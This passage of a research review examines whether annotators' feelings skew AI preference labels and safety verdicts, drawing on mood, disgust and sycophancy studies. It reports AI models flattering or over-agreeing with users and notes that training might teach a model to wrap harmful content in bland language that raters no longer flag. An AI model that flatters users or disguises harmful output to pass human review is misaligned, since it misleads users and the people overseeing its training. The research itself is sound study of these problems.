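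Breaking a rule into factual questions also changes the answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for clothes, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Some participants judged whether an item broke the rule. Others only answered factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and the researchers applied the rule to their answers. The factual answers implied more violations, and the share of people finding a violation differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 20 for meals and dogs. Explaining the context to people who answered the factual questions did not remove the difference. A developer who replaces "is this reply harmful?" with a checklist may therefore get stricter labels for the same replies.

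### What this means for the other two views

The bias view assumes that the rater has a true preference, which the feeling distorts. If the annotator who scored the reply to "Hello" had no preference, correcting for her mood would not uncover one. She would still have to give a score, and the reply's length or position on the screen might determine it instead. Developers could spend heavily on keeping raters calm and still collect guesses.

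The objection to the evidence view is that nobody can say what a feeling is evidence of until the question is clear. The earlier calculation about an uneasy tester assumed a definite fault that a model either has or lacks. But an annotator who feels uneasy about the neutral answer on Kanye West may be responding to its evasiveness or to West himself. If the only question on the form is how good the answer is, the developer can't tell which.

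Defenders of the bias view can reply that a clear question doesn't stop a feeling from influencing the answer. The question in the lift task was clear, and anxious patients still inferred danger from their anxiety. Rules also leave gaps. A guideline might ban "more graphic detail than the user needs", but a rater who is still shaken by the previous item may think that users need very little. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines can discourage subjectivity without eliminating it, and they cite a study in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not remove it.

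The finished labels also don't show whether a rater decided by the rule or by the feeling. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they do so for each label. This would help a developer find rules that people misapply. But Wu's participants readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, so a rater might also choose based on a feeling and then find a guideline that justifies the choice.

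Agreement between raters can't reveal a feeling that most of them share, and asking them again may not either. If a graphic account of a car accident upsets everyone today and again next month, each rater's scores will also match their earlier ones. Lasting strain across a whole workforce, as in the rater-state model, could have the same effect. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistent answers can still measure the wrong thing.

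## Whether findings from patients apply to ordinary raters

The bias view's account of what goes wrong is based on people with anxiety disorders, which most annotators presumably don't have. If healthy adults set their feelings aside once they have the facts, few labels depend on treating a feeling as proof, and developers need to worry mainly about raters who are unusually anxious or under strain. If healthy adults also treat feelings as proof, but less strongly, the problem could affect any dataset. People who blame the rating question would expect feelings to matter mostly where the question is vague.

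Control groups in the clinical studies gave mixed results. Social psychologists have studied a similar question in students since the early 1980s, mostly with feelings the students really had.

### The soundproof room and the weather

People in a low mood tend to report less satisfaction with life. The mood may bring sad memories to mind, which lower the rating. Or people may just notice that they feel bad and conclude that life is going badly. In that case, the effect should shrink when they think something other than their life is making them feel bad.

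In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall how they tested this two decades earlier. They put students in a small, dark, soundproof room, supposedly for a study of memory for sounds. They told some students that the room had made earlier participants tense and depressed, told others that it had made people elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. During a 25-minute wait, the students described a happy or sad event from their own lives in detail, then rated their satisfaction with life.

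Writing about a sad event lowered satisfaction, but it had little effect on students who could blame the room for their mood. Those students had also dwelt on sad memories, so the memories alone can't explain the drop. Sadness lowered satisfaction more among students who believed the room was uplifting, presumably because feeling bad despite it seemed more significant. Among happy students, beliefs about the room made no difference.

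In a second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a new spell of rain. Students were more satisfied with their lives on the sunny days, but only if the interviewer hadn't mentioned the weather. When the interviewer asked in passing what the weather was like, the difference disappeared, and again only the bad mood lost its influence.

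Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat a feeling as relevant to whatever they are thinking about unless something makes them doubt it. The students were wrong about where their feeling came from, and they corrected themselves when they noticed another source. The passenger in the lift makes a different mistake. The anxiety does arise in the lift, so noticing its source would not help. A rater still shaken by the previous item could make the students' mistake, while a rater who marks a curt reply as wrong because they dislike it makes the passenger's.

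The theory also implies that a red-teamer who has just read a transcript about abuse may give a more reliable verdict on the next one right away than two hours later. Schwarz and Clore expect moods to influence unrelated judgements more than emotions do, because a mood often has no obvious source, whereas an emotion such as anger is usually about something in particular. They expect anger to influence unrelated judgements most once it has faded into general irritation. Right after closing the transcript, the red-teamer knows why she is upset, but two hours later only the bad mood is left.

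### Larger samples and smaller effects

The original paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), covers 61 students in the first experiment and 84 people in the second. Each experiment had six conditions, with roughly 10 people per condition in the first and 14 in the second.

The weather effect was also implausibly large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts it at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. In an Australian household survey with 90,000 observations, the effect of weather on life satisfaction was close to zero. An American study of a million people found no effect, even on days unusually sunny for the season.

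These surveys didn't measure mood or draw attention to the weather, and weather seems to change mood only slightly. They are strong evidence that rain barely affects reported life satisfaction, but weak evidence about how a substantial change in mood would affect it. Simonsohn accepts that the theory may still be right. Some economists do find that daily weather affects survey answers, which they attribute to the difficulty of judging one's whole life.

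Yap and colleagues tested mood more directly in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (2017), with nine replications of varying closeness, each with 118 to 401 people. Most found no significant effect on life satisfaction, and the significant effects were much smaller than in the original studies. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* similarly reports that experimenters changed people's moods but hardly changed their answers to questions about work, health and personality. Negatively worded questions and questions about attitudes or other people were possible exceptions, but with so many tests, some of these effects could be due to chance.

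However, people know their own jobs and lives well, while a rater usually sees an answer for the first time. Feelings may have more influence when people have less information. In *The relationship between anxiety and risk taking is moderated by ambiguity*, participants played a game of pumping up an on-screen balloon without bursting it. More anxious players took fewer risks when the odds of a burst were unclear, but anxiety made no difference when the odds were clear. *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* reports that sadness made cues seem less pleasant, and that people who found them less pleasant more often took an ambiguous cue to signal punishment. Both results favour the view that feelings have more influence when a question is vague, although neither task resembles judging a chatbot's answer.

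Even where mood matters, it can make a judgement either more or less favourable. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* reviews an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the unpleasant room were less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their own housing, which must have looked good by comparison. In another experiment, people rated funny film clips more highly after an upsetting film than after a cheerful one. A red-teamer who has spent an hour reading vicious outputs might similarly find a merely rude one acceptable. Her verdict would then be more lenient, whereas the clinical findings predict a harsher one.

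### Disgust and moral judgement

Safety verdicts are often moral judgements as well as estimates of danger, so experiments on disgust and morality are closer to a red-teamer's work. Researchers have disgusted participants with foul smells, bitter drinks, a greasy desk and a film scene of a drug addict digging through a filthy toilet, then asked them to judge unrelated wrongdoing.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They expressed the results as *d*, the difference, in standard deviations, between the average judgments of the disgusted and comparison groups. A positive *d* means the disgusted group judged more harshly on average.

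| Experiments | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50, on moral violations | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published only | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished only | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| 13 sets of judgements of morally neutral acts | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.37 |

If harm ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would be less than 3 points. Landy and Goodwin calculate that the effect explains 0.3 per cent of the variation in moral judgements.

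The correction addresses the tendency of smaller published studies to have larger effects. This would happen if journals rejected small studies that found nothing, or if researchers never submitted them. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies are missing and adds invented ones that mirror the most extreme positive results. It added ten, and the effect disappeared. The method is crude, and its confidence interval still allows an effect of up to 0.10. But the uncorrected 0.11 may be too high, because participants may have judged more harshly out of disapproval of an experimenter who sat them at a greasy desk. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper bound.

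Incidental disgust probably makes little difference when people judge acts that are clearly wrong. The estimated effect is larger for neutral acts, which fits the clinical finding that feelings matter most when the facts indicate safety. But that estimate is based on few studies, and the unpublished ones showed no significant effect.

Disgusting smells and tastes had a larger effect than pictures, and imagining or remembering something disgusting had almost none. Yet the lift stories also relied on imagination, and they raised many healthy people's danger ratings. The most likely explanation is that the passenger's anxiety is part of the situation being judged, whereas a remembered smell has nothing to do with a stranger's misconduct. If so, the disgust experiments are evidence against a large effect of incidental feelings, but they don't settle whether integral feelings matter.

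How easily people are disgusted predicts their moral judgements better than momentary disgust does. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of .23 between being easily disgusted and judging acts as immoral. The effect of incidental disgust is equivalent to a correlation of about .06. The .23 correlation doesn't show that disgust produces the judgements. Landy and Piazza (2019), in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgements, and that easily disgusted people are more extreme on non-moral questions too. Some of them may just use the ends of the scale more. An annotator who writes "disgusting" in a comment may mean only that she disapproves. Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, say it is unresolved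 whether wrongdoing causes physical disgust or "moral disgust" is a figure of speech.

### Why anxious people hold on to the feeling

Gasper and Clore (1998), in *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk*, applied the logic of the soundproof room experiment to anxiety. They distinguished state anxiety, how anxious someone feels now, from trait anxiety, how anxious they usually are. When participants could blame their present anxiety on something irrelevant, those low in trait anxiety lowered their estimates of risk, but those high in trait anxiety did not.

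Gangemi and colleagues summarize the study as finding that a bad mood raised risk estimates only in people prone to anxiety. But the original abstract implies that calmer people also relied on their anxiety, since their estimates fell when they blamed it on something else. Unlike the anxiety-prone people, they stopped relying on it when they had another explanation.

Gasper and Clore's second experiment suggests why. Attributing anxiety to another source helped only people who were not usually anxious. Someone who is usually calm finds anxiety surprising and looks for a cause, while someone who is often anxious sees it as an ordinary response to the world and therefore worth trusting.

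The groups differ similarly in how positive feelings relate to judgment. In *Explicit and Implicit Affect and Judgment in Schizotypy*, people who felt better at the time thought good events were more likely to happen to them. The correlation was .21 in the control group and .42 among people who take little pleasure in company. The difference between those correlations has a p-value of .03 in a one-sided test, which would be about .055 in a two-sided test. The correlations might also arise because optimism improves people's mood.

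Ordinary adults therefore probably treat their feelings as evidence, as patients do, but to a lesser degree, and they set aside incidental feelings more easily. This matches the lift story, in which the effect was moderate in students and much larger in patients. This pattern gives the bias view a plausible mechanism in healthy raters, but does not show that the mechanism changes many labels.

### Crowdworkers' moods

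Studies of crowdworkers come closer to real annotation, but they mostly measure how well people work rather than which way they judge. Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the right mood for HIT!*, studied 600 workers who did short online tasks in a chat interface. Workers in a pleasant mood produced work of over 20 per cent higher quality, were about 19 per cent more engaged and reported over 12 per cent less mental effort. The workers arrived in these moods, so mood may not have caused the differences. Someone who finds a task easy may also be in a better mood. In an earlier experiment with information-finding tasks, mood affected how engaged workers felt but had no similar effect on their performance.

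Laboratory research suggests that low mood can make people more careful. Schwarz and Clore describe experiments in which sad participants paid more attention to the quality of an argument than happy participants did. Crowdworkers choose how much effort to put into each task, which may be why the two lines of research disagree.

Carelessness would also affect a reward model differently from emotional reasoning. Suppose attentive raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to one point of reward. If a fifth of the labels become random, the share falls to

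$$0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.684$$

and the reward gap shrinks from 1 point to about 0.77. The correct answer still wins, by less. If tired raters fall back on a shortcut such as picking the longer answer, however, carelessness would favour one kind of answer, as an emotional bias does.

Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019), in *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, did look at the direction of judgement, by having crowdworkers rate faces on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. They tested whether a run of happy faces makes the next neutral face look happier, or whether annotators think a long run unlikely and rate the next face less happy. Across ten orderings of the images, the correlation between the preceding run and the rating varied from −.19 to .33, and was significant in four. In a more controlled version, between 50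 and 58 per cent of neutral faces got a higher average rating after happy faces than after sad or angry ones, but the difference was not significant for any single face.

Each rating also correlated weakly with the annotator's previous one (between .06 and .13). This need not involve feelings, since people may stay near the point on the scale they last used.

### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

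The clinical stories asked people to imagine themselves in the lift, so the danger was their own. A rater judges text meant for someone else and is in no danger from it, so she should feel less fear and have less to reason from. Being safe herself doesn't necessarily remove the effect, though. Gangemi and colleagues report that Gasper and Clore's participants in a bad mood expected more misfortune both for themselves and in general. Raters may also feel responsible for what happens to users. A red-teamer who fears that someone will die because she passed an output may therefore be more like Lommen's obsessive-compulsive patients, whose danger ratings rose with a feeling of responsibility, than like a passenger afraid for his own life.

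Raters' feelings are real, whereas the lift task used imagined ones. A real feeling can be stronger, but a rater can also ask what caused it, and may know that she slept badly, while someone reading a story can't look for a cause in this way. The size of the effect in the lift task therefore can't be applied to raters, who might show a larger or smaller one. If Tiba is right that anxious people imagine anxiety more vividly, the gap between them and other people should narrow when the anxiety is real.

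Patients' fear is also chronic. For most raters a bad mood is temporary and out of character, so a reminder of its source should weaken its influence. This may not hold for red-teamers who have worked with disturbing material for months. If lasting strain makes distress feel normal, they might come to trust it the way people high in trait anxiety trust theirs. Gasper and Clore studied trait anxiety rather than strain from work, so this is a guess. A developer could test it by telling new and long-serving red-teamers that a session's material tends to lower people's mood, then comparing how much each group's verdicts change.

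The clinical work concerns fear, disgust and guilt, and unpleasant feelings differ in their effects. Fearful people tend to be pessimistic about the future, while angry people tend to be optimistic. A frightened rater and an angry one might therefore disagree about the same output, so "negative mood" is too coarse a measure for a study of annotators.

Preference labels may depend more on pleasure, as when a rater enjoys a flattering answer, and danger ratings are not direct evidence about that. In the 1983 experiments, only people in a bad mood changed their answers when they could blame the room or the weather. Schwarz and Clore thought that good moods prompt less of a search for causes, so a pleased rater may be less likely than an uneasy one to ask why she feels as she does. Even if she did ask, she would usually find that the pleasure came from the answer itself, and she would still have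 to ask whether liking the answer makes it accurate.

The last difference is in how the error reinforces itself. A patient's vicious circle runs within one person and doesn't change the thing they fear, such as a lift. In training, the error can change the model without changing the raters. If raters choose answers that please them, the next model produces more such answers, even if the developer has since hired new raters.

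A small bias can grow this way without anyone becoming more emotional. In the earlier example of two replies to a bereaved user, raters chose the comforting one 53 per cent of the time instead of 50. With $\lambda = 1$, one round of training multiplies the odds of that reply by about 1.13. If the developer repeats the process five times, each time starting from the latest model and collecting labels with the same bias, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.8. A model that began by giving the two replies equally often would then give the comforting one about 65 per cent of the time. This assumes that raters don't tire of comforting replies as they become more common, though some probably would.

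Fear would produce the opposite result. A patient's fear grows with each repetition of the cycle, but a model whose frightening answers lose comparisons learns to give fewer of them. If those answers were harmful, the model has improved. But it may also have learned to put the same harmful content in bland language that no longer makes raters uneasy.

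## Whether preference labels follow feelings

The lift stories and mood experiments concern judgements about danger, wrongdoing and life in general. Since 2025, several research groups have come closer to preference labels by studying whether people favour AI answers that agree with them, flatter them or treat them kindly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier work on this question from 2024, in which Hosking and colleagues found that people judged assertive answers more factual than they were, and Sharma and colleagues found that people preferred answers that agreed with the user.

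### Judging advice about one's own life

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict based on posts to a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Other people had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI reply that sided with either the poster or these critics, and answered questions from the poster's point of view. In the second, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic for only some participants.

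In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. On the seven-point quality scale, the estimated differences were 0.64 points in the first experiment and 0.46 in the second. (A rise of 0.64 on a scale that ends at 7 is at least 10 per cent, so the percentage for the first experiment probably comes from the raw averages.)

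The sycophantic replies also led participants to rate the behaviour in question as more justified, by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. Participants may therefore have given these replies higher quality ratings because the replies pleased them or because the replies convinced them. Someone who is convinced that they behaved well will think more highly of a reply that agrees. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the two kinds of reply differed both in their verdict and in how comforting they were.

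In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 participants to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One version agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. These participants were more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice had understood them best, but not significantly more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice (p = .14).

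This looks more like a taste than emotional reasoning, because people can feel understood and want more of it without concluding that the advice is right. Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports this reading. In it, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated it higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for validation and recognition of their strengths (by 0.73). The two groups gave almost the same ratings for practical advice and new perspectives (a difference of 0.07). If the pleasant feeling had influenced every judgement, these ratings should have risen too, although a sample of this size can't rule out a difference of up to about 0.27.

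In a third experiment, 1,364 people were assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no model, for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic model rated their conversations as more helpful, but "helpful" is ambiguous, so the ratings don't show that they misjudged the information. They also felt increasingly understood, whereas many ChatGPT users had quickly tired of the flattering GPT-4o update.

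### Changing the tone and keeping the verdict

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) separated kindness from agreement in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They gave 200 people posts from the same Reddit forum, each with two replies telling the poster they were in the wrong. One was an original reply by a person or a model. The other was that reply, rewritten by a model to be more receptive, which means showing that one has considered the other person's view while remaining free to disagree. For example, a receptive critic of a poem might say they can see its appeal before listing its flaws.

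The rewriting raised the quality ratings of human comments by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, but those of model answers by only 0.13 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24). Models' original answers were already much more receptive than people's, and the more receptive the original was, the less participants favoured the rewrite. The gain was just as large among participants who thought the poster was wrong (1.66 points for human comments), so agreement with the poster can't explain it. The rewrites may also have been more fluent, which could account for some of the difference.

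The smaller figure is more relevant to preference labels, since annotators usually compare two model answers that both tend to be polite. The larger one might apply if a developer compared a brusque model with a polite one.

Even the larger effect needn't be a mistake. Participants thought the poster was more likely to listen to the receptive reply, and advice that people listen to is arguably better advice. Isley and colleagues also found that more receptive replies score higher on common measures of sycophancy, even when they still tell the poster they were wrong. Researchers who use these measures therefore count some ordinary courtesy as sycophancy.

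Rewarding courtesy may still make models agree too readily. When Isley and colleagues told two models to be more receptive, the models also became more lenient towards the user. The researchers compared each model's verdict when the user told the story with its verdict on a neutral third-person version, using a scale where 0.5 means no difference overall and higher values mean more leniency towards the user. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54. The shift almost disappeared when the models answered first and then revised the answer to be more receptive. The study changed the models' instructions rather than their training, but labels that reward kindness might have a similar effect, even if no rater wanted agreement.

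### When the flattery becomes obvious

People do not simply prefer more validation. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had a model write replies to people in conflicts, using five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. The hyper-sycophantic replies glorified the user's point of view. About 500 people rated replies to personal conflicts and another 500 rated replies to conflicts at work.

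Trust in the AI and its perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but fell as the replies became sycophantic, most clearly in conflicts at work. Perceived warmth also mostly peaked with affirmative replies, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again for the most effusive ones.

These results may be compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a reply that took the user's side with one that told the user they were wrong. A user could easily prefer the first without wanting to be glorified. The questionnaires also differed. Yu and Rau asked participants whether the assistant was "just telling me what I wanted to hear", along with five similar questions, which may have made them suspicious. Mentioning the weather in the telephone experiment similarly led people to discount their mood. Annotators who aren't asked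 about flattery may be less suspicious.

### What raters chose in three datasets

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same preference in existing labels. They used three datasets: HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic collection; Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has choices from annotators in five countries. From each they took conversations in which the user made at least one claim. A language model scored how far each reply agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the preferred reply agreed with the user more than, as much as or less than the rejected one.

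| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing as if they had written the requests | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, an earlier analysis of four preference datasets also found only small differences in sycophancy between preferred and rejected replies.

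Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable. When the user had made a correct factual claim, and agreeing was therefore right, the gap was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

In their data, when exactly one reply in a pair wrongly agreed with the user, raters chose it 58 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. Raters who spotted the error and cared about it should usually have rejected that reply. Across all pairs, preferred replies were more likely to contain wrong agreement by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These small differences offer limited reassurance because in more than 80 per cent of pairs both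 replies wrongly agreed or neither did, so the rater had no such choice to make.

Raters were better at rejecting replies that wrongly contradicted the user. When only one of the two replies did so, it lost 74 per cent of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 60 per cent in the other two datasets. This asymmetry could arise because agreement feels good and contradiction feels bad, or because raters knew too little about the subject to notice the error and gave the user the benefit of the doubt.

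Results from American annotators in Community Alignment slightly favour the second explanation. These annotators preferred the more agreeable reply by 10 points when the user had made a false factual claim, but preferred the less agreeable reply by 14 points when the user had made a contested claim about themselves, where one would expect comfort to matter more. These results come from only 125 and 89 original choices, respectively, so they are weak evidence.

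The scoring adds some uncertainty. In a test on 299 replies, the language model matched the majority of three human judges 92 per cent of the time, and in all 24 errors it found wrong agreement where the majority saw none. The comparisons also didn't control for differences in length, accuracy and other qualities between the replies in a pair.

### Whose conversation it is

When a person asks for advice about a quarrel with their sister, the model may praise or criticise them. They know things about the quarrel that the model doesn't, and they have to live with the outcome. A paid annotator reading the same conversation receives none of the praise, has instructions to follow and will soon move on to another item. One would therefore expect agreement to influence the annotator less.

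The three datasets fit this expectation in one respect. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, compared with 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. When more was at stake in the user's claim, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. However, the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, Chatbot Arena has more users who seem unwilling to hear disagreement, and the preference for agreement is stronger in conversations with such users.

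Imagining being the user may be enough to produce the effect. In Cheng's first experiment, participants judged a stranger's conflict from the stranger's point of view, and sycophancy raised their ratings of the reply's quality at least as much as it did for people discussing their own conflicts. The lift stories worked similarly. A developer who tells annotators to choose as if they were the user may therefore get some of the user's feelings along with the user's preferences. Isley's participants judged as outsiders and still valued kindness, but they were comparing replies that gave the same verdict.

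### Tone compared with other features

The preference for warm answers also has to be compared with raters' other preferences. Chen and colleagues examined 29,347 answers in PRISM, for which 1,396 people wrote prompts and scored several models' answers from 1 to 100. They estimated how much the score changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation, comparing answers to the same prompt and controlling for the other features and the model that wrote the answer.

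| Feature of the answer | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases, such as "great question" | +0.09 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Judging by these figures, cheerful and validating language hardly affected preference labels. There was also no evidence that some raters consistently rewarded validation phrases more than others did, a pattern that might be expected if some were especially susceptible to them.

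However, the method could miss some of the influence of warmth. The estimates control for which model wrote each answer, so they exclude any advantage a model gained by being consistently warm. The list of phrases was also crude, and an answer can take the user's side without using any of them. The replies were short and date from late 2023, so they are weak evidence about the longer, more personal conversations people have with current models.

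PRISM also lets researchers compare what people say they want with what they reward. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. Those who rated a quality as more important tended to prefer models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. On average, however, the ratings did not predict how much participants rewarded the text features that Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent each quality. For instance, people who said they valued factuality tended to favour models that others had perceived as factual, but not answers with more names and numbers.

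The reasons people gave for their choices also matched their impressions of the answer much better than they matched its measurable features. Longer answers seemed more factual, for example, so an annotator who writes "more factual" may be responding to length. Specific comments were more informative. For example, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores.

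Leaderboards have a similar problem, because a model can win votes through style. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that the ranking on Chatbot Arena changed after an adjustment for length and formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to the number of emoji and to five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. For a single feature, an adjustment of this kind adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

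$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $x_A$ and $x_B$ might be the numbers of emoji in their answers, and $\gamma$ is how much voters reward each extra emoji. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, an answer with four more emoji than one from an equally strong model would win about 55 per cent of votes.

The adjustment can't show why voters favour a feature. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges that positive sentiment may go together with better answers. If so, $\gamma$ will include some of the effect of answer quality, and removing its effect will penalise models for giving better answers.

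### How much of the effect is feeling

No published study appears to have recorded annotators' emotions alongside their preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested their rater-state hypothesis on raters. The closest evidence is Ibrahim's three-week experiment, in which participants reported how they felt after each conversation and, each week, whether they would rather take a personal problem to the AI or to friends and family.

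Most participants still preferred people on average, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one. Positive feelings statistically accounted for 34 per cent of that difference, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.26 points, or about 3 to 70 per cent. Feeling understood accounted for 59 per cent and perceived helpfulness for 48. These shares overlap, so the 34 per cent can't be credited to mood alone. The researchers didn't assign feelings at random, so people may have felt good because the conversation was useful and preferred the AI for the same reason. The study measured whom people would choose to ask for advice, which is different from labelling an answer.

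Training can also make models agreeable without any human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge. Another model wrote the judge's grading instructions for 20 values that the researchers picked because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, although the request for them never mentioned sycophancy.

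Models trained to emphasise values such as supportiveness wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposite values. The difference for supportiveness alone was 6 points. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. This supports the view that the rating question causes the sycophancy, since its wording alone can reward agreement. A human annotator who followed such instructions would produce sycophantic labels regardless of mood.

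Feelings can explain no more than the total effect of agreement or warmth on raters' choices, at least if nothing else pushes raters the other way. Agreement clearly makes an answer more attractive to people judging advice about their own lives, probably in large part because they feel understood. Extra warmth seems to change few choices when paid annotators compare two polite model answers, and some of the changed choices are correct, though even a small shift can matter once training amplifies it.

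This limit applies only to the pleasure raters take in warm or agreeable answers. Annoyance, for example, may contribute to the lower scores for refusals, but refusals are also less useful, and the PRISM scores can't separate the two effects.

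## Whether safety and red-team verdicts follow feelings

People who judge safety are more likely to feel fear or disgust than to enjoy a warm reply. Fear and disgust both raised danger ratings in the clinical experiments, so if raters treat feelings as proof in any task, they are likely to do so when judging safety.

### Frightening images and harmful images

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images from a collection meant to expose faults in image models. Each annotator saw about 50 images, each with its text prompt. They scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and ticked reasons such as violence, sexual content or stereotyping. They also left 5,372 optional comments.

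Fear was the emotion raters mentioned most, 233 times, compared with 62 for sadness. Nearly half of the mentions of fear concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images judged not harmful. If Wang and colleagues sorted each comment by the verdict of the rater who wrote it, many raters called an image scary but still judged it not harmful, which they would not have done if they took fear as proof of harm.

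The count is a rough measure of feeling. An annotator may call a picture "disturbing" without being disturbed by it. A third of the annotators never commented, and at least a third of the comments came from 90 people who wrote more than 20 each. The count also doesn't show how often harmful images frightened people and how often harmless ones did, and both rates are needed to judge fear as evidence of harm.

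Poor image quality also affected judgements of harm, although the instructions didn't mention it. One annotator took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain". Another wrote that a different picture was not harmful and that the man just had "a bit of a distorted face".

The first annotator raised a false alarm if the developer wants to know whether the model depicts suffering, because the face was just badly drawn. But if the developer wants to know which pictures would upset viewers, the annotator was right to flag the frightening face, which the listed categories would miss.

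One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Annotators ticked "violent" 28 times and "not harmful" four times, and one commented that most people would assume the paint was blood. That is probably true of people who see the picture without its caption. A comment on a picture of a child hanging from a rail is harder to defend. The commenter feared that the child could fall, but a fall would hurt the child in the picture, not the viewer. Unless a real child copies the stunt, fear about the scene is weak evidence that the image is harmful.

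Wang and colleagues mostly interpret such comments as signs that the safety categories are too narrow. That explanation fits the paint example better than the rail example, and they don't estimate how many comments resemble each.

### Purity, care and other people

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify moral concerns in the comments. Harm ratings were 0.85 higher when a comment expressed Purity (a concern closely linked to disgust), 0.79 higher when it expressed Care (protecting others), and 0.76 higher when it expressed Equality. These differences are apparently in points on the five-point scale. Annotators also agreed slightly less about an image when comments expressed Care or Purity.

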